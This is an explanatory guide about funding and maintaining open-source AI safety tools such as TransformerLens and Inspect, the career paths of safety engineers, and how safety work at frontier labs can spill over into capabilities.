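Some people maintain open-source tools for AI safety research full-time, but there are few of these jobs, and many have funding for only a few months. A maintainer keeps a project working and decides what goes into it. Anyone can use the code for free, so the maintainer needs an employer or donor to pay for its upkeep. The most secure jobs are at organizations that need the tool for their own work. Independent maintainers who live on grants have much less security, even when their software is popular.

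### How TransformerLens outgrew its design

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models. Researchers use it to attach hooks, small pieces of code that read or change the activations at a chosen point in a model. By 2025 Nanda hadn't worked on the library for a while, and Bryce Meyer was maintaining it.

That year Meyer asked donors on Manifund, a website for funding small projects, for $10,000 to cover two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months and disclosed that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. The $10,000 works out to $60,000 a year, the rate a MATS fellow gets, but without the free housing. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time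 work until the end of the year.

He wanted the time to replace the library's basic design. To support a model, someone had to rewrite it in TransformerLens's common format. Researchers liked this because an experiment written for one model would then run on all the others. But every new architecture (the design that a family of models shares) took a lot of work. The current maintainer, Jonah Larson, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that any difference between the rewritten model and the original could cause bugs, and that support for new models fell behind the field. A slightly wrong version may still produce fluent text, so a researcher could publish a finding about a calculation that the real model doesn't do.

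Programmers call this technical debt, meaning an early design choice that slows all later work. Suppose AI developers release 30 new architectures a year, and each takes two weeks to copy and check. That is 60 weeks of work, so a full-time maintainer would fall further behind every year even if they spent no time fixing bugs.

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, loads a model's Hugging Face code unchanged and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter records which part of the code does which job, such as attention or normalization, so the library can attach hooks in the same way for every model. Contributors write one adapter per architecture, and an automated test compares the wrapped model's output with the original's. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families at its release. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, so each adapter serves nearly 190 models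 on average.

The new design also has drawbacks. The old library adjusted a model's weights by default when it loaded them, to make them easier to analyze, while the new one leaves them unchanged. A researcher who upgrades mid-project can therefore get different activations unless they switch on a compatibility mode. Larson also renamed many of the hooks. The old names still work through a translation list, which he may drop in version 4.0. The release removed an option for spreading a model across several GPUs, which people who study large models will miss until he replaces it.

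Much of a maintainer's job is making decisions like these about whose old code to break. Meyer kept version 3.0 in beta even though it already covered 90% of what people did with the library, because he wanted it to cover the rest before release.

### Why other organizations adopted Inspect

Inspect started with a salaried engineer and an institution that needed the software. J.J. Allaire led its development as a staff engineer at AISI. He had worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular open-source tools for data analysis and publishing. Allaire (2024), in *Case study*, argued that open code would let outsiders check the institute's methods and help governments, researchers and AI companies work together.

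More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, according to UK AISI, and several other governments' institutes and METR had adopted it. AISI's list of extensions includes tools by Anthropic, Hugging Face and Transluce, a nonprofit that makes software for reading agent transcripts.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, replaced its own framework with Inspect. It had run tens of thousands of samples on the old framework, which fitted its needs closely. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the switch would give it less control over the design, make it wait longer for new features, leave it with code meant for other people's purposes, and perhaps require weeks of work to move its existing evaluations. Apollo also preferred a stricter programming style, in which software checks that each function receives the right type of data.

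Apollo switched to Inspect anyway after a three-month trial. Converting its evaluations whenever a partner used a different framework had been painful, and Apollo expected Inspect to add features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. The maintainers also impressed Apollo by often answering complicated questions within minutes or hours, and many features it asked for were ready the next morning. Apollo was confident that they would maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

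Apollo's decision depended partly on the quality of the code, but also on AISI paying people to answer questions during working hours. An unpaid maintainer with a day job could hardly have offered that support.

### How Inspect Evals ran short of reviewers

Inspect Evals, the public collection of ready-made evaluations, is a separate project with different maintainers. AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact launched it in November 2024. From January 2025, AISI paid Arcadia to manage it under contract.

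Much of the early code came from volunteers. Abbas and colleagues, who ran the project at Arcadia, organized them into groups of 5 to 10 engineers for five weeks, with one project manager per group. After an introductory week, each volunteer wrote a plan for turning a published paper's test into an Inspect evaluation. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding started. Volunteers then checked one another's work in pairs. The collection had more than 70 evaluations after eight months.

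The volunteers were unpaid, but checking their work still took money and effort. To limit the cost of the 5% check against the original paper's result, they often tested only 10% to 20% of the data or spent at most $100. Abbas and colleagues found it a substantial burden to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

Suppose an update to a shared library could affect 120 evaluations. Rechecking them all at $100 each would cost $12,000. If each check took a person two hours, all 120 would take 240 hours.

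In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked AISI to increase the project's staffing from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. But AISI had budget constraints, and a new requirement to include sales tax further reduced what Arcadia could spend, so its three-month, £53,000 contract paid for only 1.2. Arcadia's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal on Manifund for another $50,000, explains how this affected users. The maintainers aimed to give a first response to bug reports and proposed changes within three days, and to follow up on changes within 24 hours. They calculated that meeting these targets at least 80% of the time took 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, but they expected to have fewer than 45.

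Users had other complaints. Some didn't trust the evaluations and repeated the quality checks themselves, so several organizations did the same work. A new version of one Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from running and, without anyone noticing, changed how others behaved.

The appeal reached its goal. Two of the donors were Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. They were giving away money that others had entrusted to them, and both said that a larger funder should take over.

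With the extra money, Arcadia would have had £90,000 for three months, enough for the equivalent of three full-time people. That is about £120,000 per person per year, though it includes management and isn't a salary. Most of the team worked part-time. One engineer also had a senior job at an Australian bank, another was finishing a degree, and a third was contracting for Anthropic.

In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* explains that the collection had become too big to maintain as one package. Two evaluations might need different versions of the same library, but a normal installation can have only one. Careful review made the evaluations more reliable but discouraged submissions. Authors now keep an evaluation in their own online repository and submit a short file that points to it. Most quality checks no longer block a submission,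 and users see the results and decide for themselves.

The project also has a new maintainer. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), a page for the November release, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, in that role. It also says the project accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. The web developer described earlier could still build an evaluation and list it, but would have to find someone else to review the code.

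### Who pays, and who decides what to build

| Who pays | Example | How secure it is | Who sets priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small donors | Meyer at TransformerLens | A month or two, sometimes longer | Mostly the maintainer |
| A government | Allaire at AISI | An ordinary job, while the institute still needs the tool | The institute |
| A client | Arcadia at Inspect Evals | Until the contract ends, and the next one may be smaller | The client, within the contract |
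| A university | NNsight | As long as a research grant or a degree | Usually a professor |
| A company | Anthropic's Petri | Well paid, while the company uses the tool | The company |
| A nonprofit devoted to tools | Meridian Labs, Generality Labs | As secure as the nonprofit's own funding | The nonprofit |

Small grants give engineers the most freedom but the least security. Anthony Duong, who also maintains the interpretability tools SAELens and Neuronpedia, wanted to work full-time on Inspect. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, he asked for about $15,000 a month to replace as much as possible of what he could earn in industry. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000, and then another $10,000 when the first month went well. Duong worked for seven months, the last five unpaid, so the $20,000 came to less than $2,900 a month, about a fifth of what he had asked for.

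The projects accepted 56 of Duong's changes, and Meridian Labs based one of its packages and part of another on his code. Hobbhahn had discussed longer-term funding with him, but Duong was still looking for it when he last reported, and someone without savings would have had to stop after two months.

Grants can also end for reasons unrelated to the maintainer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made many small grants to individuals since 2017, announced in 2026 that it was closing. Its managers wanted to do other work, and some of their favorite grants, including some to individuals, had been legally complicated. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says other funders have moved into the area. One new platform, Lightcone Commons, accepts applications from individuals and expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

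The closed fund's successor mainly supports early-stage projects, usually with less than $150,000, according to EA Funds. That suits someone starting a tool better than someone maintaining one. A maintainer could perhaps present version 4.0 as a new project, but would find it harder to do that with two years of bug fixes.

A government salary is much steadier, but the employer decides what the engineer works on. A contract has some of the disadvantages of both grants and employment, because the client sets the budget and can cut it every few months. Arcadia's technical lead, Jay Bailey, wrote that the developers were remote contractors and that a restructuring had left him unsure what would happen with hiring. Remote contracts do let people work from almost anywhere, and Bailey was in Australia.

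NNsight, a library that does some of the same things as TransformerLens, comes from David Bau's research group at Northeastern University. Universities can support a tool for years, but students graduate, and their careers usually depend more on new papers than on fixing old code. Neuronpedia runs models for its users, so someone has to pay for servers every month and restart them when they fail.

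Companies can pay maintainers the most, but other companies may not trust the tools they build. Anthropic released Petri, a set of tests for tendencies such as deception, in October 2025. Rival labs had good reason to hesitate over tests that Anthropic could rewrite. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, the evaluation nonprofit that Allaire founded, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

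Engineers who want a career maintaining open-source research tools should look first for an employer that already relies on the tool. Before accepting a grant, they should ask what happens when it ends. They should also keep enough savings or part-time work to cover a funding gap of several months, since such gaps seem to be normal.

### What is a maintainer worth?

Download counts are the easiest measure to find and one of the worst. Many teams run automated tests every time they change their code, and each run may install the library again. A team that runs its tests 50 times a day on four versions of Python could download a library 73,000 times a year. A researcher who installs it once and uses it every day counts as one download. Downloads also rise when a popular package installs the library automatically, even if nobody uses it directly.

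The number of projects that depend on a library is more informative. A commenter on Meyer's appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo. But that count includes abandoned projects, and it leaves out private code, so it may miss the most serious users.

A better estimate starts with the time users save compared with the best alternative. Suppose 200 researchers use a library regularly and would each lose 20 hours a year if they had to use something else. The library saves 4,000 hours a year, about as much as two full-time engineers work.

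That is the value of the library, and the maintainer's value is different. If the maintainer leaves, the code still works the next day. The losses grow as new models come out and other software changes:

Value of the maintainer = users × hours saved per user × share lost without the maintainer

| Time since the maintainer left | Share of the savings lost | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 200 × 20 × 0.25 = 1,000 |
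| Second year | 75% | 200 × 20 × 0.75 = 3,000 |

With these invented numbers, the maintainer is worth half an engineer in the first year and one and a half in the second. A donor who cuts the funding may see little damage for several months and conclude that the money wasn't needed. The maintainer will probably have another job by the time the damage is obvious.

The formula also leaves out wrong results, which can matter more than lost hours. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model, scored 63.7 on a well-known test of general knowledge in one evaluation framework and 48.8 in another. If everyone uses the same framework, differences like that disappear from their comparisons, but everyone also shares its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in Inspect Evals could spread through the whole field. An hour spent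 checking a scorer that 50 teams use is therefore worth far more than an hour spent checking one team's private copy.

Users' statements are useful evidence if they are specific. Arcadia collected several from AISI staff for its appeal, so they were bound to be positive. But one reported that the US government's AI testing center had based its version of a cybersecurity evaluation on the one in Inspect Evals. That is better evidence than praise because it identifies work that someone would otherwise have had to do.

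Maintainers have to appeal for $10,000 at a time even though their tools are valuable. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, something that everybody needs but nobody has enough reason to pay for alone. At Arcadia's rate, three full-time maintainers cost about £360,000 a year. If ten organizations each gain £60,000 from a tool, it is worth £600,000, well above the cost of the maintainers. But no single organization would pay £360,000 to gain £60,000, and each can use the tool for free if the others pay. This is a good argument for a government or a large foundation to pay for such tools, as Nanda and Hobbhahn suggested.

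### What happens when a maintainer leaves?

TransformerLens survived a change of maintainer, partly by luck. Larson had spent ten years developing enterprise software and other tools. He had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job, and Meyer introduced him to the library. Larson followed the work on version 3.0 from summer 2025, started contributing that fall, and took over in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer kept helping, and Larson released version 3.0 two months later.

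Larson's path should encourage software engineers, because he came to the project through software development rather than interpretability research. But relying on such a handover would be a mistake. If Meyer hadn't known a capable engineer interested in the subject, a half-finished redesign could have stalled. Even a very good programmer would need time to learn why the old code worked as it did, and only Meyer may have known some of the reasons.

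Inspect has more people behind it, but it also depends heavily on Allaire. PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages, lists 12 packages under his account, 10 of which belong to Inspect. Much of the work has passed through him, but other people may also have permission to publish these packages, so the project wouldn't necessarily stop without him. His move toward Meridian Labs was less risky for Inspect than it might have been, because the nonprofit also develops tools for it.

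If a maintainer leaves, someone else can always copy the open-source code and continue developing it. Users then still have the software, but they lose the person who answered their questions. The new maintainer also has to convince them to switch to the new copy. If two groups try this at once, users may split between two versions that slowly become incompatible.

The best protection is a second person who can already maintain the tool. Meyer's $3,000 for the contributor he was mentoring was a cheap way to prepare one. Written instructions and automated tests also help, and they matter more now that coding agents use both.

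### What changes when agents can write the code

Inspect Evals already gives much of its routine maintenance to coding agents. Its *AGENTS.md* file has instructions for them on jobs such as repairing a failing test, reviewing a proposed change, and searching transcripts for signs of cheating. When an agent repairs an evaluation, it goes through a checklist and rates how well it understands each item. It makes the change if its confidence is high, tries and writes down its questions if its confidence is medium, and leaves the item for a person if its confidence is low.

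People remain responsible for code written with AI agents. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use agents but requires a human to review and test all the code before submitting it. An AI model reviews each submission first, then a maintainer does. Contributors also have to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers don't want to argue with an AI without knowing it.

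Agents save maintainers time on repairs, but they also make it easy for other people to send code. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to review each change. Ten changes a week take 10 hours, but if agents let the same contributors send 40, reviewing them takes a full working week. Inspect Evals' notice about approved contributors gives no reason for the new rule, but the time needed for review is a likely one. Asking outsiders for logs instead of code makes sense when code is easy to produce, because a log shows that the problem is real.

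The rule may also make it harder to find the next maintainer. Larson and Duong both became known by contributing code. A project that accepts code only from people it already trusts needs another way to discover newcomers, such as inviting those who send the best bug reports.

Writing adapters is especially well suited to agents because a test can check whether the wrapped model matches the original. Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft an adapter from the name of a model's architecture, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job. He would then spend less time adding models and more on choices that no test can settle, such as how to name a new kind of hook, which old experiments to keep supporting, and when a difference is small enough to ignore.

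Agents might also let organizations do without shared tools. GitHub's rewrite showed that agents can rebuild a very large program when they have a working version to copy, and anyone can copy Inspect and TransformerLens. If Apollo were deciding now whether to switch, features that would once have taken months to build might take days or weeks, which weakens one of its main reasons for switching. Its own framework would also still fit its needs better.

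Its other reasons still hold. Private frameworks would make evaluations harder to share and scores harder to compare, and each organization would have to find its own bugs. An agent can copy Inspect's code quickly, but the copy wouldn't have hundreds of outside users reporting mistakes. For a maintainer, good tests and agreed standards are becoming more valuable than the code, since an agent can rewrite the code but needs the tests to check the new version.

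## Where do engineers go after their first safety jobs?

After a few years on a safety team, an engineer can take on harder engineering, lead research, manage people, start an organization, or return to the ordinary software industry. Nobody seems to have counted how many take each path. The paths overlap, since many research leads manage people and some founders still run experiments.

| Direction | What takes up more of the week | What takes up less |
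|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | Designing systems that several teams share, reviewing code, deciding what to build | Tasks that someone else has defined |
| Research lead | Choosing questions, interpreting results, writing papers | Programming |
| People or research manager | One-to-one meetings, hiring, project plans | Programming and experiments |
| Founder | Raising money, recruiting, deciding what the organization does | Long stretches of technical work |
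| General industry | Customers' problems and the employer's products | AI safety |

### Staying an engineer

A junior engineer might fix an evaluation that keeps crashing overnight, while a senior engineer decides whether all of the team's evaluations should move from containers to virtual machines. The senior engineer has to estimate the cost, persuade researchers whose experiments will run more slowly, and plan the move so that nobody loses a month of results. Senior engineers still write code or direct agents that write it, but their mistakes also waste other people's time.

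Few engineers have risen as far as Tom Brown. According to Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), he was a self-taught engineer with a B-minus in linear algebra. He founded a startup, helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where his team was overseeing a huge expansion of computing infrastructure in 2025. Because he is a founder and the infrastructure serves the whole company, his career shows how far engineering can lead more than what a safety engineer should expect.

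Engineers at a large lab can move to a different technical subject without changing employers. Emmanuel Ameisen, for example, explains in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that he was fine-tuning Anthropic's production models and following interpretability out of interest, until he became fascinated enough to work on it. He went on to be the first author of *Circuit Tracing*.

### Becoming a research lead

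For most engineers, the hardest part of becoming a research lead is probably learning to choose questions. Before asking an engineer to test whether a new dataset reduces a model's misbehavior, for example, a lead has to decide whether the question is worth a month of computing and which result would make the team stop.

Leads also have to write papers, because other researchers judge their choices largely by what they publish. An engineer who built the software for ten papers may be a middle author on all ten, and readers can't tell from that whether the engineer ever chose a research question. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine learning PhD program probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Someone who wants to lead a team normally needs a stronger record, unless the employer has already seen them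 run projects well.

Engineers can build this record without leaving their jobs. They could start by proposing the next experiment on a colleague's project, then take on a small question of their own and write up the answer as first author. If that goes well, they could supervise one other person's project. An engineer who dislikes writing the first paper will have found that out before changing jobs.

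Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that he spent three years hoping to become a machine learning expert and made little progress, then managed the transition in nine months. His biggest obstacle was accepting that he was a beginner again. He was learning machine learning rather than leadership, and as a co-founder he had unusual freedom to spend nine months on it. But a senior engineer who starts doing research has a similar problem, because colleagues who used to come to them for answers now find mistakes in their experiments.

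Daniel Ziegler, who got into OpenAI after six weeks of study, went from engineering to leading research in about five years. When Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him for *PhD or programming?*, his job was to turn researchers' ideas into prototypes and run experiments to improve them. According to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI, working on GPT-3 and on training models with human feedback, and two at Redwood Research. He then led METR's research on agents and has since left the organization. The bibliography *Daniel M. Ziegler* lists technical papers up to November 2025, including METR's original paper on time horizons.

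### Do research leads need a doctorate?

80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, but it gives no figures. Anthropic says that its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers. Both can be true, because a paper's first author doesn't have to lead a team.

Google DeepMind has safety leads with and without doctorates. Rohin Shah, who heads its safety team, has a doctorate from Berkeley, but Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability research, doesn't have one. Nanda went from Cambridge to a series of research internships and then to Anthropic, according to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he had been in the field for about four years and was leading the Google DeepMind team. Chris Olah, who started Anthropic's interpretability research, has no university degree.

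Founders of safety organizations also differ in whether they have doctorates. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) lists eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles. Dan Hendrycks, Adam Gleave and Owain Evans have doctorates, while Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky don't.

A doctorate clearly isn't required everywhere, but a handful of famous people is too few to tell how much it helps. Some of them also became leads by starting something themselves when the field was small, so they didn't need anyone to select them for the job. Nanda's case is better evidence for an engineer who hopes to be promoted.

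Even an exact version of the 80,000 Hours claim wouldn't settle the question. Suppose that 80 of a field's 100 research leads have doctorates. How much the degree matters depends on how many people have one and don't lead:

| | With a doctorate | Share who lead | Without a doctorate | Share who lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 800 people, 80 leads | 10% | 200 people, 20 leads | 10% |
| Field B | 400 people, 80 leads | 20% | 600 people, 20 leads | 3.3% |

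A doctorate makes no difference to the chance of leading in field A, but people with one are six times as likely to lead in field B. Some of that gap may exist because people who want to lead research are more likely to get a doctorate. Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell which field AI safety resembles.

Ziegler left a doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years. An engineer who started a six-year program in 2027 would finish in 2033, five years after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The degree is probably not the fastest way to a lead role for someone who already works on a research team and can publish there. It makes more sense for an engineer who wants to be a professor, which requires a doctorate, or who can't find a job where they can try out their own ideas.

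### Becoming a manager

A people manager hires, sets expectations and deals with poor work, while a research manager concentrates on the project. MATS's *Research Manager* describes the job as talking to fellows and mentors about what a project needs, commenting on papers, making sure there is a sound plan for finishing, and sometimes joining the research in a supporting role. Some of MATS's research managers later lead their own teams. At some employers, neither kind of manager sets the research direction. Google DeepMind, for example, has had people managers separate from its research leads.

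Demand for managers seems strong. 80,000 Hours says a shortage of them makes safety jobs hard to get. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to improve the field is to find more Amplifiers, people who make others more productive. He compared them to technical program managers at software companies.

The author of MATS's 2024 report estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten hires. The benefit to a team is smaller if it promotes one of its own engineers, because it loses most of that person's engineering:

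Net gain = (*h* × *p*) − *e* − (*n* × *d*)

Here *h* is the number of new hires and *p* is how much each produces, compared with an ordinary team member. The engineering that the new manager gives up is *e*. The team already has *n* other people, and each loses a share *d* of their output if the new manager is worse than the old arrangement. For a team with six other people:

| Situation | Calculation | Net gain, in ordinary team members |
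|---|---|---|
| Five hires, all fully productive | 5 × 1 − 1 | +4 |
| Five hires in their first year, half as productive | 5 × 0.5 − 1 | +1.5 |
| The same, but the new manager was worth two engineers | 5 × 0.5 − 2 | +0.5 |
| The same, and everyone else loses 10% | 5 × 0.5 − 2 − 6 × 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Money for only one hire, in the first year | 1 × 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the MATS estimate doesn't apply to every team. A nonprofit that can't afford more staff gains little from a manager's capacity to supervise them. Promoting the best engineer also means losing the most engineering work. A good engineer who is patient with people would be a smaller loss and may manage better.

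Many good engineers don't want to become managers. An engineer who fixes a bug can see the test pass the same day, but a manager may wait a year to find out whether a hire was a mistake. Engineers may also worry that their skills will become outdated as managers, because the tools are changing quickly. Kidd argues that the AI safety field makes the problem worse by giving researchers more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than the people who build organizations. He runs an AI safety organization and calls his post "a lot of hot takes", so this is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

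Engineers who become managers often fail in predictable ways. They keep the most interesting bugs for themselves, then hold everyone up when interviews fill their week. They rewrite a colleague's code instead of explaining what was wrong with it. They put off telling someone that their work isn't good enough and turn to problems with the cluster, which are more urgent and less awkward.

An engineer considering management could sensibly try it first by supervising one intern or new colleague for three months, with an agreement that they can return to full-time engineering afterwards. Without that agreement, going back looks like a demotion, so a bad manager may stay in the job for years.

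### Starting an organization

MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research. It had trained 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 program, so 10% would be about 45 people. The number of startups would be lower if some alumni co-founded the same one.

This figure is a bad estimate of how often engineers in general become founders. MATS doesn't report engineers separately, and its fellows are highly selected. According to Kidd, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd told Into AI Safety that alumni succeed partly because they leave with references from leading researchers and results they can show to donors. An engineer who has spent three years keeping a cluster running may be just as capable but have neither. The figure also includes any organizations that have since closed.

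MATS followed up the fellows who had extended their research in spring 2024 and found that one had co-founded an organization, Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. The published percentages fit a group of 18, which would make the share of founders about 6%. In a group this small, the difference from 10% could easily be due to chance. If each person had a 10% chance of becoming a founder, a group of 18 would produce one founder or none about 45% of the time.

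Founders do little engineering in their first year. Kidd says big nonprofit funders often start by giving founders enough money for three to six months, which is enough to produce a first result. A founder with six months of funding has to start looking for more after about three months, while also hiring people who will want to know whether their jobs will last. Researchers can follow a standard path of papers and references, but Kidd thinks founders have no equivalent.

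Shlegeris held other jobs in AI safety before becoming chief executive of Redwood Research. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit, before starting at Redwood in mid-2021, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. When he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he was Redwood's chief technology officer and led its interpretability research. As chief executive, he still does research and writing. His job at the institute combined research with outreach, so he had practice explaining the work to outsiders before he had to raise money for it.

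Kidd thinks AI safety should encourage more founders, because each good organization can recruit and train many people. A commenter with long experience of reviewing grants replied that the best organizations came from people who had thought and written a lot about the risks. He expected that urging young people to start companies would mostly produce companies that sell training environments to the big labs, which he thought would probably make things worse. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. The commenter said that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years.

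*There should be more AI safety orgs* also argues for more founders but concedes that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organization, find a mentor and build something from within. This is still good advice for most engineers. The exception is someone who has already built a tool that several organizations depend on, as J.J. Allaire had with Inspect before he founded Meridian Labs.

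### Leaving, and sometimes coming back

Engineers leave AI safety for common reasons such as money, family or a bad manager. Some also lose their funding or stop believing that their research will help. Other employers want most of their skills. A cloud company can use someone who has built sandboxes for hostile programs, and any firm that trains its own models needs people who can find out why a run went wrong. 80,000 Hours lists these backup options as an advantage of the career.

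An engineer who moves to a general software job may be relieved that customers and revenue settle many questions a safety team would argue about for weeks. But they will usually have less say in what the work is for, and if they stay away from AI safety for long, their knowledge of current models and their contacts in the field will go out of date.

Catherine Olsson left engineering and later returned to technical work. She studied computer science and brain science at MIT, then started a doctorate in neuroscience at New York University, which she told Wiblin and Harris she found solitary and slow. She left in 2016 with a master's degree and worked at OpenAI and then Google Brain. In January 2019 she joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, to work on grants related to AI risk (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*). One of her first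 tasks was interviewing doctoral students for a fellowship.

She was still there in July 2020, when Collins (2020) profiled her in *Catherine Olsson ’08*. By August 2022 she was working on interpretability as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022). So a break of at least a year and a half from engineering didn't end her technical career. Returning may be harder now that the tools change so much in a year, though someone who has been away also has fewer old habits to unlearn.

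Neither grantmaking nor policy fits any of the five directions in the table. 80,000 Hours notes that technical people can often move into AI governance, where few others have their training.

### What happened to everyone else?

Brown, Ziegler, Shlegeris, Nanda and Olsson are easy to trace because their careers went well. Podcast hosts rarely interview engineers whose grants ran out after eight months, or who have happily maintained the same training pipeline for six years. All five also started early. Ziegler joined OpenAI in 2018, when far fewer people were competing for these jobs, and an engineer who took the same steps in 2026 would probably get a different result.

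MATS's 2025 alumni survey has a similar bias. In its table, 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort work at an AI safety organization, but its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The survey appears to include four people from the spring 2024 extension, all listed at frontier labs. When MATS followed up with everyone in that extension in December 2024, 61% had full-time safety work, 17% had no job, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had hoped to join a frontier lab and had done so. Some may have joined one later, but it may also be that the people with good news to report were the ones who answered the survey.

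A better study would follow everyone who took an engineering job at a safety organization in a given year, whether or not they stayed. It would record each person's job every year for at least five years, along with their degree, what they spend their time on, and whether they left by choice. If 10% of 200 engineers had founded organizations, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether founding is common or rare.

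A rough study of where these engineers went would take less than five years. Many papers from 2021 and 2022 list what each contributor did, so a researcher could identify who built the infrastructure and look up where they work now. People with no public profile would be the hardest to find, and they are also the most likely to have left.

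## Does engineering at frontier labs speed up the AI it is meant to make safe?

Some safety engineering at frontier labs does speed up AI progress. An engineer on a lab's safety team may write code that also helps the lab train a more powerful model. People in AI safety call this capabilities spillover, and they worry that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting models. The amount of spillover depends mostly on who else uses the engineer's work. Nobody has measured it well, and people who share the same view of AI's dangers disagree about whether engineers should take these jobs.

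### How safety work can make AI more powerful

Safety engineers can speed up AI development most directly through shared code. Safety teams often use the same training software as the rest of the lab. If a safety engineer makes that software load data faster, the team training the next commercial model gets the improvement too, whether or not the engineer intends it or hears about it.

Some safety methods also improve the product. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to control and easier to sell, and sales help pay for the next model. Labs now also use their own models for research, so an engineer who stops a coding agent from ignoring its instructions may both make the agent safer and speed up the lab's research.

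Other companies also benefit from published findings and open tools. A competitor might learn from an interpretability paper why its model wastes memory, and a company can use an open evaluation framework to choose the more capable of two models. But publishing also gives safety methods to companies that wouldn't have developed them. Labs seem to worry about what they disclose. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted METR's assessment so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other AI developers.

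Safety work also improves a lab's reputation, which helps it hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. Some of these people presumably work on making models more capable. An engineer who builds a safety evaluation may therefore help Anthropic hire someone to make its next model more capable, even if nobody outside the safety team runs the evaluation.

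### Which engineering jobs have the most spillover?

This ranking is a judgment based on who uses the work.

| Task | Who else benefits | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Making the main cluster or pre-training code more efficient | Everyone training models | Very high |
| Improving shared software for reinforcement learning | Teams teaching models to program or do math | Very high |
| Building coding agents and research tools for the whole lab | Most researchers | High |
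| Collecting human ratings of model answers | Product teams | High |
| Running an evaluation platform that all teams use | Teams choosing between versions of a model | Medium |
| Building interpretability software | Possibly teams looking for ways to improve training | Low so far, but uncertain |
| Building filters and monitors | Product teams that need them to launch | Low to medium |
| Securing model weights and sandboxes | Mostly the lab's defenders | Low |
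| Building an evaluation only the safety team uses | Almost nobody directly | Very low |

The first row matches the view in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) that building larger models contributes most to acceleration. The guide ranks work done after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, much lower. That low ranking is probably out of date, because labs have since used reinforcement learning to teach models a great deal of programming and mathematics.

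Even the work in the last row can speed up AI development. If a safety team tests how well models find security holes, another team could train the next model to score higher on the test. A good result can also help a company justify a launch. The engineer can reduce the risk of training on the test by restricting access to its tasks, but has little control over how the company uses the result.

### What happens to a 5% saving

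Suppose a lab uses 100 units of computing a month, all of it running on shared training code, and safety work gets 10 of them. An engineer makes the code 5% cheaper to run, so the same work now takes 95 units. If the lab divides the 5 spare units as it divides the rest:

Safety: 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 units

Everything else: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 units

A company-wide improvement that gives the safety team 0.5 extra units gives the rest of the lab 4.5. The engineer could have given the safety team the same 0.5 units by improving code that only it uses by 5%, since the team has 10 units. An engineer who joined a lab to help with safety should therefore usually prefer to work on the safety team's own tools, even though the improvement looks ten times smaller on a company-wide chart.

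The lab decides how to split the savings between safety and other work. If safety's share were 20%, the same improvement would give safety 1 unit and everything else 4. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discusses requiring companies to spend some percentage of their computing on safety research. Engineers should ask how a lab actually uses its computing, because it may not keep its promises. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its team working on the control of very advanced AI. In 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing, according to 80,000 Hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

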